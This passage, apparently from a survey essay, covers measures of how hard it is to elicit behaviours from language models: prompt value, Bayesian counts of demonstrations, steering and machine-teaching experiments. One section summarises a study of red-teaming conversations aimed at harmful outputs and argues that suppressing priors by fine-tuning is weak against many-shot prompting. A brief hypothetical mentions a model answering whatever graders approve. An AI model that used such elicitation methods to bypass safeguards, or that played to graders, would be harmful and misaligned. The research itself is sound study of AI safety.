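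Pass prefers the median to the average because a few lucky thoughts can dominate an average. If one thought in a million contains the decisive idea and the rest don't help, nearly all the average probability comes from thoughts that a sample of ordinary size will miss. The median is much easier to estimate. By Pass's theorem, 64 runs with the prompt and 64 without place both estimated medians between the true 30th and 70th percentiles with at least 97% probability.

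Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, take the lucky thoughts into account. They consider tasks whose answers a computer can check. A solver could find a proof by trying every possible proof in turn, without having learned any mathematics, so learning from past data can only save time. They prove that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information that the data provide about the solution. They measure search time as the smallest value of t/F(t), where F(t) is the chance of finding a verified answer within t steps. Pass objects that estimating this value can take exponentially many samples. But the median has a weakness too, because it may not move when a prompt raises the share of successful thoughts from one in a thousand to one in ten. That change matters a great deal to someone who can retry a thousand times and needs only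 one success.

Counting tokens also makes the result depend on how a particular model works. In *LLM Complexity*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave five open models twelve standard computer science problems and compared the number of tokens they generated with each problem's worst-case running time. The rank correlations were only 0.008 to 0.213. One model needed more tokens to sort a list with 50% accuracy than to solve the subset-sum problem with the same accuracy, although sorting has fast algorithms and subset sum has none known to be fast in every case. The models' token counts correlated much more strongly with one another, with an average rank correlation of 0.836. The number of tokens a model generates is thus a poor guide to difficulty in the classical sense, but this is less of a problem for a measure meant to be relative to a model.

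### A trial on school mathematics

Pass tried the measure on twelve problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. In one, 300 birds visit a lake on the first day, twice as many on the second, and 200 fewer than that on the third, and the task is to find the total. For each problem, the prompt was the first step of the worked solution (here, that 600 birds came on the second day), and the target was the correct final number (here, 1300). The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small open model that generates reasoning before its answer.

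For each problem, Pass sampled 64 stretches of thinking with the prompt and 64 without, and computed the probability of the correct number at every possible stopping point. It weighted each token the model generated 32 times as heavily as each token the model only read, since a model can read many tokens in parallel but has to generate them one by one. Pass put the first step of the solution inside the model's thinking, as if the model had written it. In a preliminary comparison, the step had much less effect in the user's message, so the results may overstate how much the same words would help someone who can only write user messages.

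In six of the twelve problems, the prompt had a positive value at the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the runs. In the other six, it was harmful, made little difference or had mixed effects, so a correct hint evidently doesn't always help.

Counting the model's thinking in the formula changed the hint's value from negative to positive in five of the six favorable cases. When the model had to answer at once, these five hints made the correct number *less* likely, perhaps because the intermediate result competed with the final one, so the simple formula without thinking would have given them a negative value. When the model could think first, it reached a high probability of the right answer sooner with the hint.

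Pass also repeated the calculation with the thinking counted at the lower rate used for reading, as if it were already available. Several of the positive values then fell almost to zero, which suggests that those hints had mainly saved time. Others stayed well above zero, so those hints had probably also led the model to better reasoning. In some of the less favorable problems, the sign of the value depended on the percentile, and the same hint helped some runs and hurt others. The experiment used only twelve problems and one small model, so it shows that such reversals happen but not how common they are, and Pass offers it only as an illustration.

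### Padding the target

Prompt value depends heavily on the choice of target. Suppose a model proves a conjecture without help, and someone appends 100 random tokens to the proof without invalidating it. At 17 bits per token, they add about 1,700 bits to the surprisal of the text. A prompt that consists of those tokens and an instruction to include them removes nearly all of the added bits, so it has a large value for the padded proof even though it contributed nothing to the mathematics.

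The score Xie's team used should have the same weakness. The team tested whether instructions to choose rare words or to imitate human writing would inflate the score, and neither had much effect. But padding supplies information about the output, which these instructions don't. If a prompt accounts for 30 of a text's 300 bits, its share is 10%. Adding 1,700 bits of padding to both the text and the prompt raises the share to about 86%.

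Pass considers the formula correct in such cases and the choice of target mistaken, and proposes scoring a standard form of the result instead of the exact text. This is easiest when a program can check the result. The target then becomes the checker's verdict, "accepted", and the proof itself only has to appear in the thinking. Padding cannot add surprisal to a fixed verdict. The prompt's value becomes the logarithm of the ratio of the median cost of reaching an accepted result without the prompt to the median cost with it. Replacing the proof checker with a scoring function would extend prompt value from single texts to behaviors.

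For essays or designs, which no program can check, Pass suggests having another model reword the target without changing its meaning. The rewording might remove random padding but would keep a useful idea. Pass has not yet formalized or tested this proposal, and it would work only as well as the rewriting model can tell substance from padding.

### Value, length and the prompt's own surprisal

Prompt value applies to a given prompt and output, while Cosma's measure requires a search over prompts. Prompt value takes much less computation. If the model doesn't think before answering, it requires only 2(n + 1) next-token probabilities for an output of n tokens. However, only the search establishes whether a shorter prompt would have done as well.

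The two measures can also disagree about how far away an output is. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.49. Under greedy decoding, the second answer requires a prompt of at least one token. But a prompt can contribute only about one bit toward that answer, because the model already samples it about half the time.

A third option is the prompt's surprisal, −log₂ P(p), which measures how much information it takes to specify the prompt, regardless of what the prompt makes the model do. *Artificiality's First Exam* allows one model to run the prompt and another to calculate its surprisal. A model that reads "1, 3, 5, 7, 9" and continues with 11 and 13 needs no prompt, so the continuation has a complexity of zero in that context. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compress prompts with the model that will run them, which makes the compressed length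 nearly equal to the prompt's surprisal.

A prompt's value is most informative when compared with its surprisal. Describing an output by way of a prompt takes −log₂ P(p) bits for the prompt and −log₂ P(z | p) bits for the output. The total is shorter than a direct description of the output only if the prompt's value exceeds its surprisal. For example, a plain request with a surprisal of 40 bits might remove 150 bits from the surprisal of a long answer, a net saving of 110 bits. The user did not supply those 110 bits, so they must come from what the model had already learned. A prompt that spells out 1,700 bits of random padding adds about 1,700 bits to its own surprisal and removes about as many from the output's, so the padding adds almost nothing to the net saving.

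Like prompt lengths, bit counts depend on conventions as well as on the model. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* counts even the separators between pieces of text and the rule for cutting long inputs as parts of the code, so bit counts from studies with different conventions are not directly comparable.

### The user's side of a conversation

People often reach an output over several turns, and what they type depends on what the model has replied. Pass suggests valuing each message given the conversation up to that point and adding up the results, but notes that the sum leaves out the user's effort in choosing what to type. Burden, Cebrian and Hernandez-Orallo (2024), in *Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models*, instead apply the third option, the surprisal of the input, to the whole of the user's side. If u₁, …, uₙ are the user's messages and hᵢ is the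 conversation up to the end of turn i, the conversational complexity is

CC = K(u₁) + K(u₂ | h₁) + … + K(uₙ | hₙ₋₁)

In principle, K here is relative to the user, so CC measures how hard the messages are for that person to come up with. The model's replies don't count toward CC, but they reduce how much later messages add to it. For example, the question "What is its population?" is easy to predict after a question about the capital of France and the answer "Paris". The minimum conversational complexity of an output is the lowest CC of any conversation that leads to it.

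Burden and colleagues estimated each term by the surprisal of the message under LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from 2023. They applied this to about 40,000 conversations from Anthropic in which people had tried to get harmful responses from four types of model. Each conversation came with a harmlessness score, and the team compared the most harmful fifth with the most harmless fifth. The harmful conversations tended to be longer and more complex, though the two groups overlapped a lot.

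Complexity added little information beyond length in these data, since the correlation between them was 0.949. The two measures did differ in how quickly high values became rare. The team fitted power laws, in which a larger exponent means a faster decline. For length, the exponents were 13.8 for harmless conversations and 5.2 for harmful ones. For complexity, they were nearly equal, at 5.0 and 4.7. The team treats the fits as only suggestive because the data cover too narrow a range to establish a power law.

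The team also trained a classifier to recognize harmful conversations from length and complexity alone. The AUROC in the table is the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column gives the lowest complexity of any harmful conversation in the data.

| Type of model | Harmful / harmless conversations | AUROC | Lowest complexity |
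|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 1,401 / 361 | 0.818 | 43.7 bits |
| Context distillation (training to respond as if a safety prompt were present) | 6,211 / 1,385 | 0.737 | 52.5 bits |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 158 / 3,580 | 0.622 | 56.8 bits |
| Rejection sampling (choosing the safest of several responses) | 22 / 2,467 | 0.455 | 73.5 bits |

The classifier did worst on the two types of model that rarely gave harmful responses. Each figure in the last column is only the lowest that people happened to find, which weakens the team's reading of the column as a ranking by safety. The people writing the messages were not trying to keep them short or predictable, and the minimum of 22 conversations will tend to be higher than the minimum of 6,211 even if the difficulty is the same. A fairer comparison would have people or programs put equal effort into finding the simplest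 successful conversation for each model.

Burden's team estimates risk from complexity by adding up 2^(−CC) times the harm over all possible conversations. Simple conversations dominate this sum, since one at 43.7 bits has nearly a billion times the weight of one at 73.5 bits. When CC is a surprisal under LLaMA-2, the weight is the probability that LLaMA-2 would write the user's messages, so the sum estimates the expected harm if LLaMA-2 were the user. Real attackers write differently, and the team acknowledges that the estimate would be too low if people deliberately crafted complex messages. The team also argues that the risk from any realistic population of users is at most a constant times this sum, but that guarantee holds only for true Kolmogorov complexity, not for LLaMA-2's probabilities.

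## The number of demonstrations needed, by Bayes' rule

People can often demonstrate a behavior that they cannot put into words. The smallest number of demonstrations needed to produce a behavior is another measure of its complexity for the model. Unlike prompt length, this number comes with a theory that predicts it from how probable the behavior was before the model saw any demonstrations and how strongly each demonstration favors it over the alternatives.

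### In-context learning as inference over tasks

Pretraining teaches a model only to continue documents, and few of these are lists of worked examples, yet pretrained models can learn from such lists in a prompt. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces this ability to the coherence of ordinary documents. Short biographies, for example, usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model predicts the rest of a biography better if it infers from the opening lines what kind of document it is, so pretraining teaches it to make such inferences. When a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, the same kind of inference leads GPT-3 to complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

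On this view, the model's prediction is a weighted average over tasks:

p(answer | context) = Σ p(answer | task, context) · p(task | context)

Before any demonstrations, each task's weight is its task prior, which reflects how often pretraining documents called for that task. Bayes' rule then multiplies each weight by the probability of the demonstrations under that task and rescales the weights to add up to one.

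Xie and colleagues proved that, for documents generated by hidden Markov models (random processes in which each token depends on an unseen state), the right task comes to outweigh the others as demonstrations accumulate. The proof assumes that the task belongs to the pretraining mixture. It also requires each demonstration to carry enough information to outweigh the unusual format of the prompt, since the text of a biography seldom goes from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) shows that the weight of the wrong tasks, relative to the right one, shrinks exponentially with the number of demonstrations, and shrinks faster when the closest wrong task differs more from the right one.

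### The count for two tasks

Suppose that only two tasks have any weight: the behavior we want, with prior ρ, and the model's default behavior, with prior 1 − ρ. Let P⁺ be the probability of each demonstration under the first task and P⁻ its probability under the second. Each demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of the wanted behavior by P⁺/P⁻, so after n demonstrations the odds are

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (P⁺/P⁻)^(K·n)

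The constant K allows for demonstrations that count as more or less than one full update. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, introduced it because demonstrations consist of many tokens and some are more informative than others. Setting the odds to one and solving for n gives the number of demonstrations at which the two tasks are equally probable:

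n = log((1 − ρ)/ρ) / (K · log(P⁺/P⁻))

With P⁺ = 0.8, P⁻ = 0.4 and K = 1, each demonstration doubles the odds in favor of the behavior. If the prior probability is one in a thousand, the odds start at 999 to 1 against, and ten demonstrations make them about even by multiplying the odds in favor by 1,024. A prior of one in a million, a thousand times smaller, requires only about ten more demonstrations, or 20 in total.

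Plotting the probability of the behavior against the number of demonstrations gives a many-shot curve. In this example, the probability is an average of 0.8 and 0.4, weighted by the current probabilities of the two tasks:

| Demonstrations | Prior of one in a thousand | Prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 5 | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 60.2% | 40.0% |
| 15 | 78.8% | 41.3% |
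| 20 | 80.0% | 60.5% |
| 25 | 80.0% | 78.8% |

Both curves stay flat at first, then rise steeply and level off at 80%. Someone who tried five demonstrations of the first behavior would gain about one percentage point and might well give up. The prior determines when the rise comes, and P⁺ determines how high it goes. Reaching a threshold of 75% takes 13 demonstrations for the first behavior and 23 for the second, but no number of demonstrations reaches 85%.

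With base-two logarithms, each demonstration supplies K · log₂(P⁺/P⁻) bits of evidence, which is exactly one here. For a small prior, log₂((1 − ρ)/ρ) is almost the same as −log₂ ρ, so the number of demonstrations is roughly −log₂ ρ divided by the bits of evidence in each. −log₂ ρ is the surprisal of the task, or the length of its codeword in an ideal code for tasks drawn from the model's prior. If the theory is right, counting demonstrations therefore measures the task's description length relative to the model. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) also uses description length, bounding the model's error in terms of the length of a description of the whole prompt.

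### When the count and the prior come apart

Two behaviors with the same prior can need very different numbers of demonstrations. Suppose both have a prior of one in a million, which takes about 20 bits of evidence to overcome. If a French answer is a billion times more probable under the task of answering in French than under the default, each demonstration supplies about 30 bits, so one is enough. A demonstration of a slight preference for shorter answers might supply only a tenth of a bit, so it would take about 200.

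Longer demonstrations usually carry more evidence. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), one geometry problem with its worked reasoning is about 30 times as long as one example from BANKING77, a collection of short customer questions to sort by topic. A few hundred geometry problems fill a context that has room for thousands of BANKING77 examples. Comparing the two tasks by number of demonstrations would therefore mean little without also comparing tokens or bits.

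The number needed also depends on which demonstrations are chosen. The example with 0.8 and 0.4 assumes that every demonstration shows the behavior. If the behavior occurs only 80% of the time and the demonstrations are a faithful sample, one in five is a counterexample, which divides the odds by three (0.6/0.2). The average gain then falls from one bit to 0.48 bits, and overcoming a prior of one in a thousand takes about 21 demonstrations instead of ten. The average gain under faithful sampling is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two tasks, which also measures the difference between tasks in the theorems on in-context learning. Counterexamples are also why Wenliang's team found that an unbroken run of ones was a better prompt for a coin that favors ones than a typical sample of its tosses.

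Demonstrations that are equally probable under both tasks provide no evidence for either one. In the earlier example, a model might give either true answers or whatever answers graders will approve. If the demonstrations come only from questions that graders judge correctly, both tasks assign them the same probability, so the odds stay at their prior value no matter how many demonstrations the context contains. The number of demonstrations needed to elicit the less probable behavior is then infinite, even if its prior is 40%.

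With more than two tasks, the task most similar to the intended one usually determines how many demonstrations are needed. Demonstrations in formal French quickly rule out answering in English, but may take much longer to rule out answering in informal French. A behavior outside the pretraining mixture has a prior of zero, so its posterior probability stays at zero after any number of demonstrations.

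### Fitting the law to many-shot curves

To compare the theory with measurements, Arora and colleagues turned it into a formula for the probability of the next demonstration after n others. For two tasks it reads

p(n) = [ρ · (P⁺)^(Kn+1) + (1 − ρ) · (P⁻)^(Kn+1)] / [ρ · (P⁺)^(Kn) + (1 − ρ) · (P⁻)^(Kn)]

Fitting this formula to a measured curve estimates all four parameters. When the prior is small, P⁻ sets the starting level, P⁺ sets the plateau, K controls the steepness, and ρ shifts the rise left or right. The team compared the law with a logistic curve and with two versions of the power law that Anil and colleagues had fitted to many-shot curves earlier in 2024.

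The first tests used synthetic data with a known prior. The team trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on documents drawn in equal proportions from five hidden Markov models. Models with only one or two layers did not learn in context, so the averages exclude them. In the table, the error is the root-mean-square difference between curve and data, divided by the average measured probability. For the extrapolation test, the team fitted each curve to the first 5% of the data points and used it to predict the rest.

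| Curve | Synthetic data, all points | Synthetic data, extrapolation | Seven real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian law | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian law extrapolated best, though it fitted the full curves no better than the alternatives. Its fitted parameters also made sense. The priors were noisy but roughly equal across the five processes, as they should have been, and K tended to rise with the length of the demonstrations.

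The last column covers seven instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Llama families, with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The team tested them on reasoning questions, personality questionnaires and behaviors that developers try to suppress. Here the errors were several times larger, and the four curves did about equally well. The logistic curve had the lowest average error, and the Bayesian law's small lead over the two power laws was not statistically significant. Arora's team therefore describes real models' behavior as compatible with Bayesian inference but does not claim to have proved that they perform it. Many formulas produce an S-shaped curve, so a good fit on real data is weak evidence for any one of them. The argument for the Bayesian law is that its parameters can be interpreted, and the synthetic tests support that interpretation.

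### What fine-tuning changes

If fine-tuning makes a behavior rarer, the task prior may have fallen, or the model may have lost some of its knowledge of the task, which would show up in the law as a lower P⁺. Only a lower P⁺ limits what demonstrations can achieve, however many are given.

Arora and colleagues looked for both effects by fine-tuning their synthetic models on documents from just one of the five processes. After enough fine-tuning, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that process, and larger models needed more training before this happened. Smaller amounts of fine-tuning changed the priors a great deal but changed the models' knowledge of each process much less. Preference tuning, which trained the models to prefer documents from one process over documents from the others, lowered P⁺ for every process, including the preferred one, and all four curves fitted worse as the training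 went on.

The team then compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one with only pretraining and one that was also instruction-tuned. The instruction-tuned version had lower fitted priors for the disfavored behaviors, but the fitted probability of the task climbed close to its maximum in both versions as demonstrations accumulated. Instruction tuning had apparently made the behaviors less likely by default without limiting how far demonstrations could raise their probability. Arora's team suggests this may be because instruction tuning still uses so little computation compared with pretraining.

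The formula implies that lowering the prior is a weak defense, because the number of demonstrations needed grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the prior is reduced. However, the comparison involves only one pair of models, and its fitted parameters can partly compensate for one another, so a somewhat lower ρ with a higher K can produce nearly the same curve. The experiments with preference tuning also show that later training can do more than shift the prior.

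### Demonstrations and steering as two ways to shift the odds

If demonstrations work by shifting the odds between tasks, other interventions might shift the same odds directly. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, combined demonstrations with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the activations of one of the model's layers (the numbers passing through it). To find the vector for a behavior, they averaged the layer's activations over texts that show the behavior and subtracted the average over contrasting texts. Steering doesn't change the weights, but it acts inside the network, so it doesn't count as eliciting a behavior through the input.

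Their model of the combined effect, with m for the strength of the steering and N for the number of demonstrations, is

log odds = a · m + b + γ · N^(1−α)

The constant b is the log of the prior odds, a sets how much a unit of steering shifts them, and γ sets the evidence from the first demonstration. Steering therefore works like a change of prior, while demonstrations add evidence. When α is greater than zero, later demonstrations add less than earlier ones. The odds become even at

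N* = [−(a · m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

If α is zero, this is the earlier count with steering added. If α is one half and γ is one bit, a behavior with a prior of one in a thousand needs about 100 demonstrations, and one with a prior of one in a million needs about 400. At this α, doubling a behavior's surprisal quadruples the count. The count therefore still ranks behaviors by their priors, provided α and γ are the same for all of them, but it exaggerates the differences in surprisal.

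Bigelow and colleagues fitted the model to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using five sets of yes-or-no questions about personality traits and beliefs that Llama seldom endorses by default. The contexts contained up to 128 demonstrations. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98. The correlation between predicted and measured crossover points N* was 0.97. Near a crossover, a small increase in steering or a few extra demonstrations changed Llama's answers abruptly.

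These results are stronger evidence that log odds add up than the fit of a single S-shaped curve is, because the two interventions could have interacted in many other ways. However, the effect of steering was linear only over a moderate range of strengths, and steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The equation describes averages over many questions, and a model's answers to single questions may not follow it. The declining value of later demonstrations in the equation also comes from earlier measurements, not from Bayes' rule, which would make α zero if demonstrations were independent.

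### What a description is worth in demonstrations

A written instruction can also shift the odds, so it may be possible to express the value of prompt text as a number of demonstrations. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) defines the value of a task description as the number of extra demonstrations a predictor would need in its place to reach the same expected error. The measure requires only the predictor's errors with and without the description, so it applies to both an ideal Bayesian predictor and a language model.

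They calculated the ideal value for linear regression, where the task is a list of d unknown coefficients and each demonstration is one noisy data point. Suppose the description gives an estimate of every coefficient, as precise as c data points would give if each informed all the coefficients equally. If the predictor knows little else about the task, the description is worth about c + d + 1 demonstrations. The extra d + 1 are needed because real data points are random and inform some combinations of the coefficients less than others. With five coefficients and c = 100, the description is worth about 106 demonstrations.

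The description is worth far fewer demonstrations if it might concern a different task. In the same example, a 10% chance that it does reduces its value to 4.7 demonstrations, and making the description more precise barely helps, because nothing in the context shows whether it applies. Demonstrations do show this, so after 100 of them, the same doubtful description is worth another 83.5. Even for an ideal predictor, then, the number of examples that a description can replace isn't fixed, and a behavior that is hard to produce with either alone may be easy to produce with both.

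Language models often fall short of these values when they have to answer without reasoning first. Nguyen and colleagues gave six models a few numbers drawn from a bell curve and asked for the next one. The description was a sentence giving the probable value of the mean and the precision of that estimate, and it was as informative as 36 of the numbers. For an ideal predictor, its value was 34.6 demonstrations. Five of the models could be run without reasoning, and none of the five then reached a third of that value. With reasoning, four of the six models predicted almost as accurately as the ideal predictor. The value of a description, and presumably the shortest sufficient prompt, therefore depends on whether the model reasons before it answers.

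### The dispute over Bayes' rule

The count of demonstrations assumes that models weigh evidence roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this through the martingale property, which concerns a model's predictions from data that it makes up itself. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin and invents tosses 51 to 74. The invented tosses contain no new information about the coin, so on average they must not change the prediction. With Z₁, Z₂, … for the observations, the property requires for all n and k that

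p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

Every Bayesian predictor that treats the order of the observations as irrelevant has this property. Order should be irrelevant for coin tosses and for independent demonstrations of a task. Falck's team gives the example of a drug company that reviews a trial halfway, with results from 50 of 100 patients, and has a language model fill in the rest to help decide whether to stop early. If the model violates the property, the results it generates could change its conclusion about the drug, even though they add no new data.

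The team tested six models released between 2020 and 2023, including Llama 2 7B and GPT-4. Given 50 real coin tosses and asked to generate 25 more, most models stayed within the range expected of an ideal Bayesian predictor. GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more common when the models generated 100 tosses. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property even over short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated from Bayesian behavior on a task about symptoms and diseases written in ordinary language.

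Long continuations are a harsh test, as the team acknowledges. A model that departs from Bayesian prediction at only 1% of the steps has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. In addition, the violations concern text that the model generates, whereas the number of demonstrations needed depends on how it responds to text it is given. Still, the formula for that number assumes that the order of the demonstrations doesn't affect the prediction. If it does, the same ten demonstrations may be enough in one order and too few in another.

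Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exactly Bayesian and measure the deviations in extra bits of surprisal per prediction, compared with an ideal Bayesian predictor. They prove that the average extra surprisal from using a single order of the examples equals the extra surprisal from averaging the predictions over all orders, plus an amount that is never negative, so the effect of order can be measured in bits. After 256 examples, a single prediction by Qwen2.5-7B had 0.020 extra bits of surprisal for sequences of two symbols and 0.039 for sequences of four symbols. The 14-billion-weight version had 0.011 and 0.022 extra bits.

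The predictions were also closer to those of the Bayesian predictor than to the raw symbol frequencies, especially after few examples. These losses are small compared with the one bit of evidence per demonstration in the worked example. However, the results come from random symbols and two models of one family, and the team mixed each model's predictions with 1% of a uniform distribution before scoring to avoid probabilities near zero. The results do not show that the same models weigh whole tasks correctly.

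In other coin experiments, poor priors were part of the problem. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested initially gave heads too high a probability. A sentence stating the coin's true bias had little effect on the models without instruction tuning, but all the models moved toward the right value after being shown tosses. A Bayesian update that discounts older tosses described this movement best. Each step of the update multiplies the accumulated counts by a factor γ (unrelated to Bigelow's γ) before adding the new toss. The fitted values of γ ranged from 0.31 to 0.91.

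With a constant factor γ, such discounting would cap the total evidence at the equivalent of 1/(1 − γ) undiscounted tosses. For Llama-3.1-8B, with a fitted factor of 0.88, the cap is about eight. If the same cap applied to demonstrations worth one bit each, no number of them could overcome a prior of one in a thousand. But many-shot curves keep rising over dozens of demonstrations, so the cap doesn't apply to demonstrations so simply. The coin in the experiment also changed its bias halfway through, from 75% heads to 25%, and an ideal predictor that suspected such changes would discount old tosses too.

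Larger models do not reliably follow Bayes' rule more closely than smaller ones. In *BayesBench* (2026), models received 100 tosses, one per turn, and predicted the next. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to even odds, while larger models were frequently overconfident, with predictions too close to 0 or 1. An overconfident model would switch to a behavior after fewer demonstrations than the formula predicts.

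Allowing models to reason makes a much larger difference. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models to identify one of eight invented classes of protein from experimental results. The prompt included the prior and all the relevant distributions. Without reasoning, the models ended up assigning the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning, recent models computed nearly exact probabilities, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal agent throughout. On harder problems with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the right answer only when it could also run code.

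These successes do not directly support the theory of demonstrations, because the models applied Bayes' rule as an explicit calculation with the prior stated in the prompt, whereas the prior in the theory is implicit in the weights. The failures without reasoning are closer to ordinary in-context learning, and they suggest treating the formula as an approximation to be fitted for each model, as Arora's and Bigelow's teams did.

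### Curves that flatten or fall

In the two-task formula, another consistent demonstration never lowers the probability of the behavior, but in real models it sometimes does. *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) measured translation into languages with little training data. Quality rose, then leveled off after roughly 16,000 to 65,000 tokens of demonstrations, far below the models' limit of a million, and declined as the context filled up. Arora's team left the last tenth of each context out of its fits because many models got worse there.

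Performance can also start to decline after a single demonstration. *QCalEval* (2026) tested how well models that read images could sort plots from quantum-computing experiments. Gemini-3.1-Pro improved from 44.4 points without demonstrations to 84.7 with five, and Gemma-4-31B improved from 49.2 to 81.5. But all five Qwen3.5 models did best with one demonstration and got worse with more. If the threshold were just below such a peak, a model would reach it with one demonstration but not with five. Failure with many demonstrations therefore does not rule out success with fewer, so finding the smallest sufficient number requires testing each count in turn.

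## Whether simpler concepts need fewer examples

Bayes' rule relates the number of demonstrations a model needs to the prior probability it gives the task, but nobody can read that prior directly from the model's weights. Estimating it from many-shot curves and then using it to explain the same curves would be circular. An independent test is to choose a formal language in advance, rank concepts by the length of their shortest description in it, and check whether concepts with longer descriptions need more examples. A positive result requires both that the number of examples follows the model's prior and that the prior favors concepts with short descriptions in the chosen language. If the test fails, either assumption could be wrong.

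### Choosing the smallest set of examples

The number of examples needed also depends on who picks them. Most learning theory assumes that examples arrive at random. In machine teaching, a teacher who knows the concept picks the smallest set of examples that identifies it. The size of that set is the teaching dimension, as Liu and Li (2026) explain in *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*.

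The teaching dimension ignores how long the examples are. Teaching size instead adds up the bits in all the inputs and outputs. *When Redundancy Matters* (2024) gives a set in which 0100 becomes 00, 001 becomes an empty string and 00 stays 00. These three examples have a total size of 13 bits.

A learner that always adopts the shortest program consistent with the examples needs only enough examples to rule out every shorter program, but finding the smallest such set is hard. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that finding the fewest examples that settle a query is NP-complete even for a finite list of hypotheses, so no known method is fast in every case. *Finite Biased Teaching with Infinite Concept Classes* (2018) proves that no algorithm can always find the smallest set for concepts written as arbitrary programs, although a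 learner given that set can identify the concept.

### GPT-3 and short programs

*Think Big, Teach Small* (Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues, 2021) applied machine teaching to language models. Its concepts are written in P3, a language that has seven instructions and can express any computation. The instructions move a pointer along a tape, change the symbol under it, print that symbol, or open and close a loop. A concept's complexity is the number of instructions in its shortest program. The program "o" prints the first character of the input, and the single example 0 → 0 identifies it to a learner that prefers short P3 programs. The single example 0 → 011 is also enough to identify "o+oo", which prints 011 if the input starts with 0 and 1 if it starts with 1.

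The main comparison used eight concepts, one for each program length from one to eight. Thirty volunteers, GPT-2, four sizes of GPT-3 and two program-search systems received the minimal set of one to three examples, then two more, then another three. At each stage they predicted the outputs for the same five new inputs. Accuracy rose with more examples and generally fell as the concepts became more complex. The largest GPT-3 did better than the average volunteer at every stage, but larger versions of GPT-3 did not consistently beat smaller ones.

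The team then gave the largest GPT-3 a sample of 300 concepts:

| Instructions in shortest program | Minimal set | Two more examples | Five more examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 37% | 47% | 75% |
| 3–4 | 20% | 39% | 47% |
| 5–6 | 7% | 19% | 30% |
| 7–8 | 10% | 19% | 22% |

Setting a threshold on these accuracies gives approximate counts of the examples needed. At 35%, programs of one or two instructions need only the minimal set, those of three or four need up to two extra examples, and longer ones need more than five. This order matches the prediction, though the two longest groups hardly differ. The minimal set would always be enough for a learner with P3's own simplicity prior, but it was rarely enough for GPT-3, so GPT-3's prior matches P3's only loosely.

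Output length may explain part of the trend, because a longer answer gives the model more chances to get a character wrong. In the eight-concept comparison, accuracy rose unexpectedly for the longest programs, which the team attributed mostly to short outputs in the test items.

### Rules about numbers

*Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2024) avoided the problem of output length by asking only for yes or no. Each prompt taught an invented word, "bnik", with ten positive and ten negative examples, followed by a new case to label. In one example, Alice has 10 of 15 apples, and the label is yes or no depending on whether she has "bnik" of the apples.

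The concepts came from a grammar with operators for equal, unequal, greater, less, multiplication, "and" and "or". A concept's minimal description length is the number of operators in its shortest formula. For example, "less than 5" is x < 5, with length one, and "between 5 and 10" is (x > 5) ∧ (10 > x), with length three. The team discarded any concept that gave nearly the same answers as a shorter one, because a model could score well on it by learning the shorter concept.

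The team tested 18 concepts of each length from one to five on two sizes of Gemma 2 and two of Qwen2. As length increased, average accuracy fell from 83% to 66% for Gemma 2 9B and from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B. Guessing would give 50%. The correlation between length and average accuracy was −0.96 for Gemma 2 9B, −0.90 for Gemma 2 27B, −0.88 for Qwen2-7B and −0.85 for Qwen2-72B. The last was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065).

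Each correlation is computed from five averages, each over 18 concepts, which hides the differences among those concepts. Counting operators also treats "less than 5" and "less than 37" as equally complex. More importantly, the number of examples was always 20, so the experiment measured accuracy rather than how many examples each concept needs. A low score at 20 examples does not show whether accuracy rises later, with more examples, or levels off at a lower value.

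### Automata measured in bits

Herrmann, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2025), in *Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction*, used concepts whose description length is easy to state in bits. A probabilistic automaton is a set of states joined by arrows, each labeled with a token. It produces text by starting in a random state, repeatedly following a random arrow and writing down the arrow's token. With n states, m arrows and v tokens chosen from a vocabulary of V, its code length is

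log₂ (V choose v) + m · (2 log₂ n + log₂ v)

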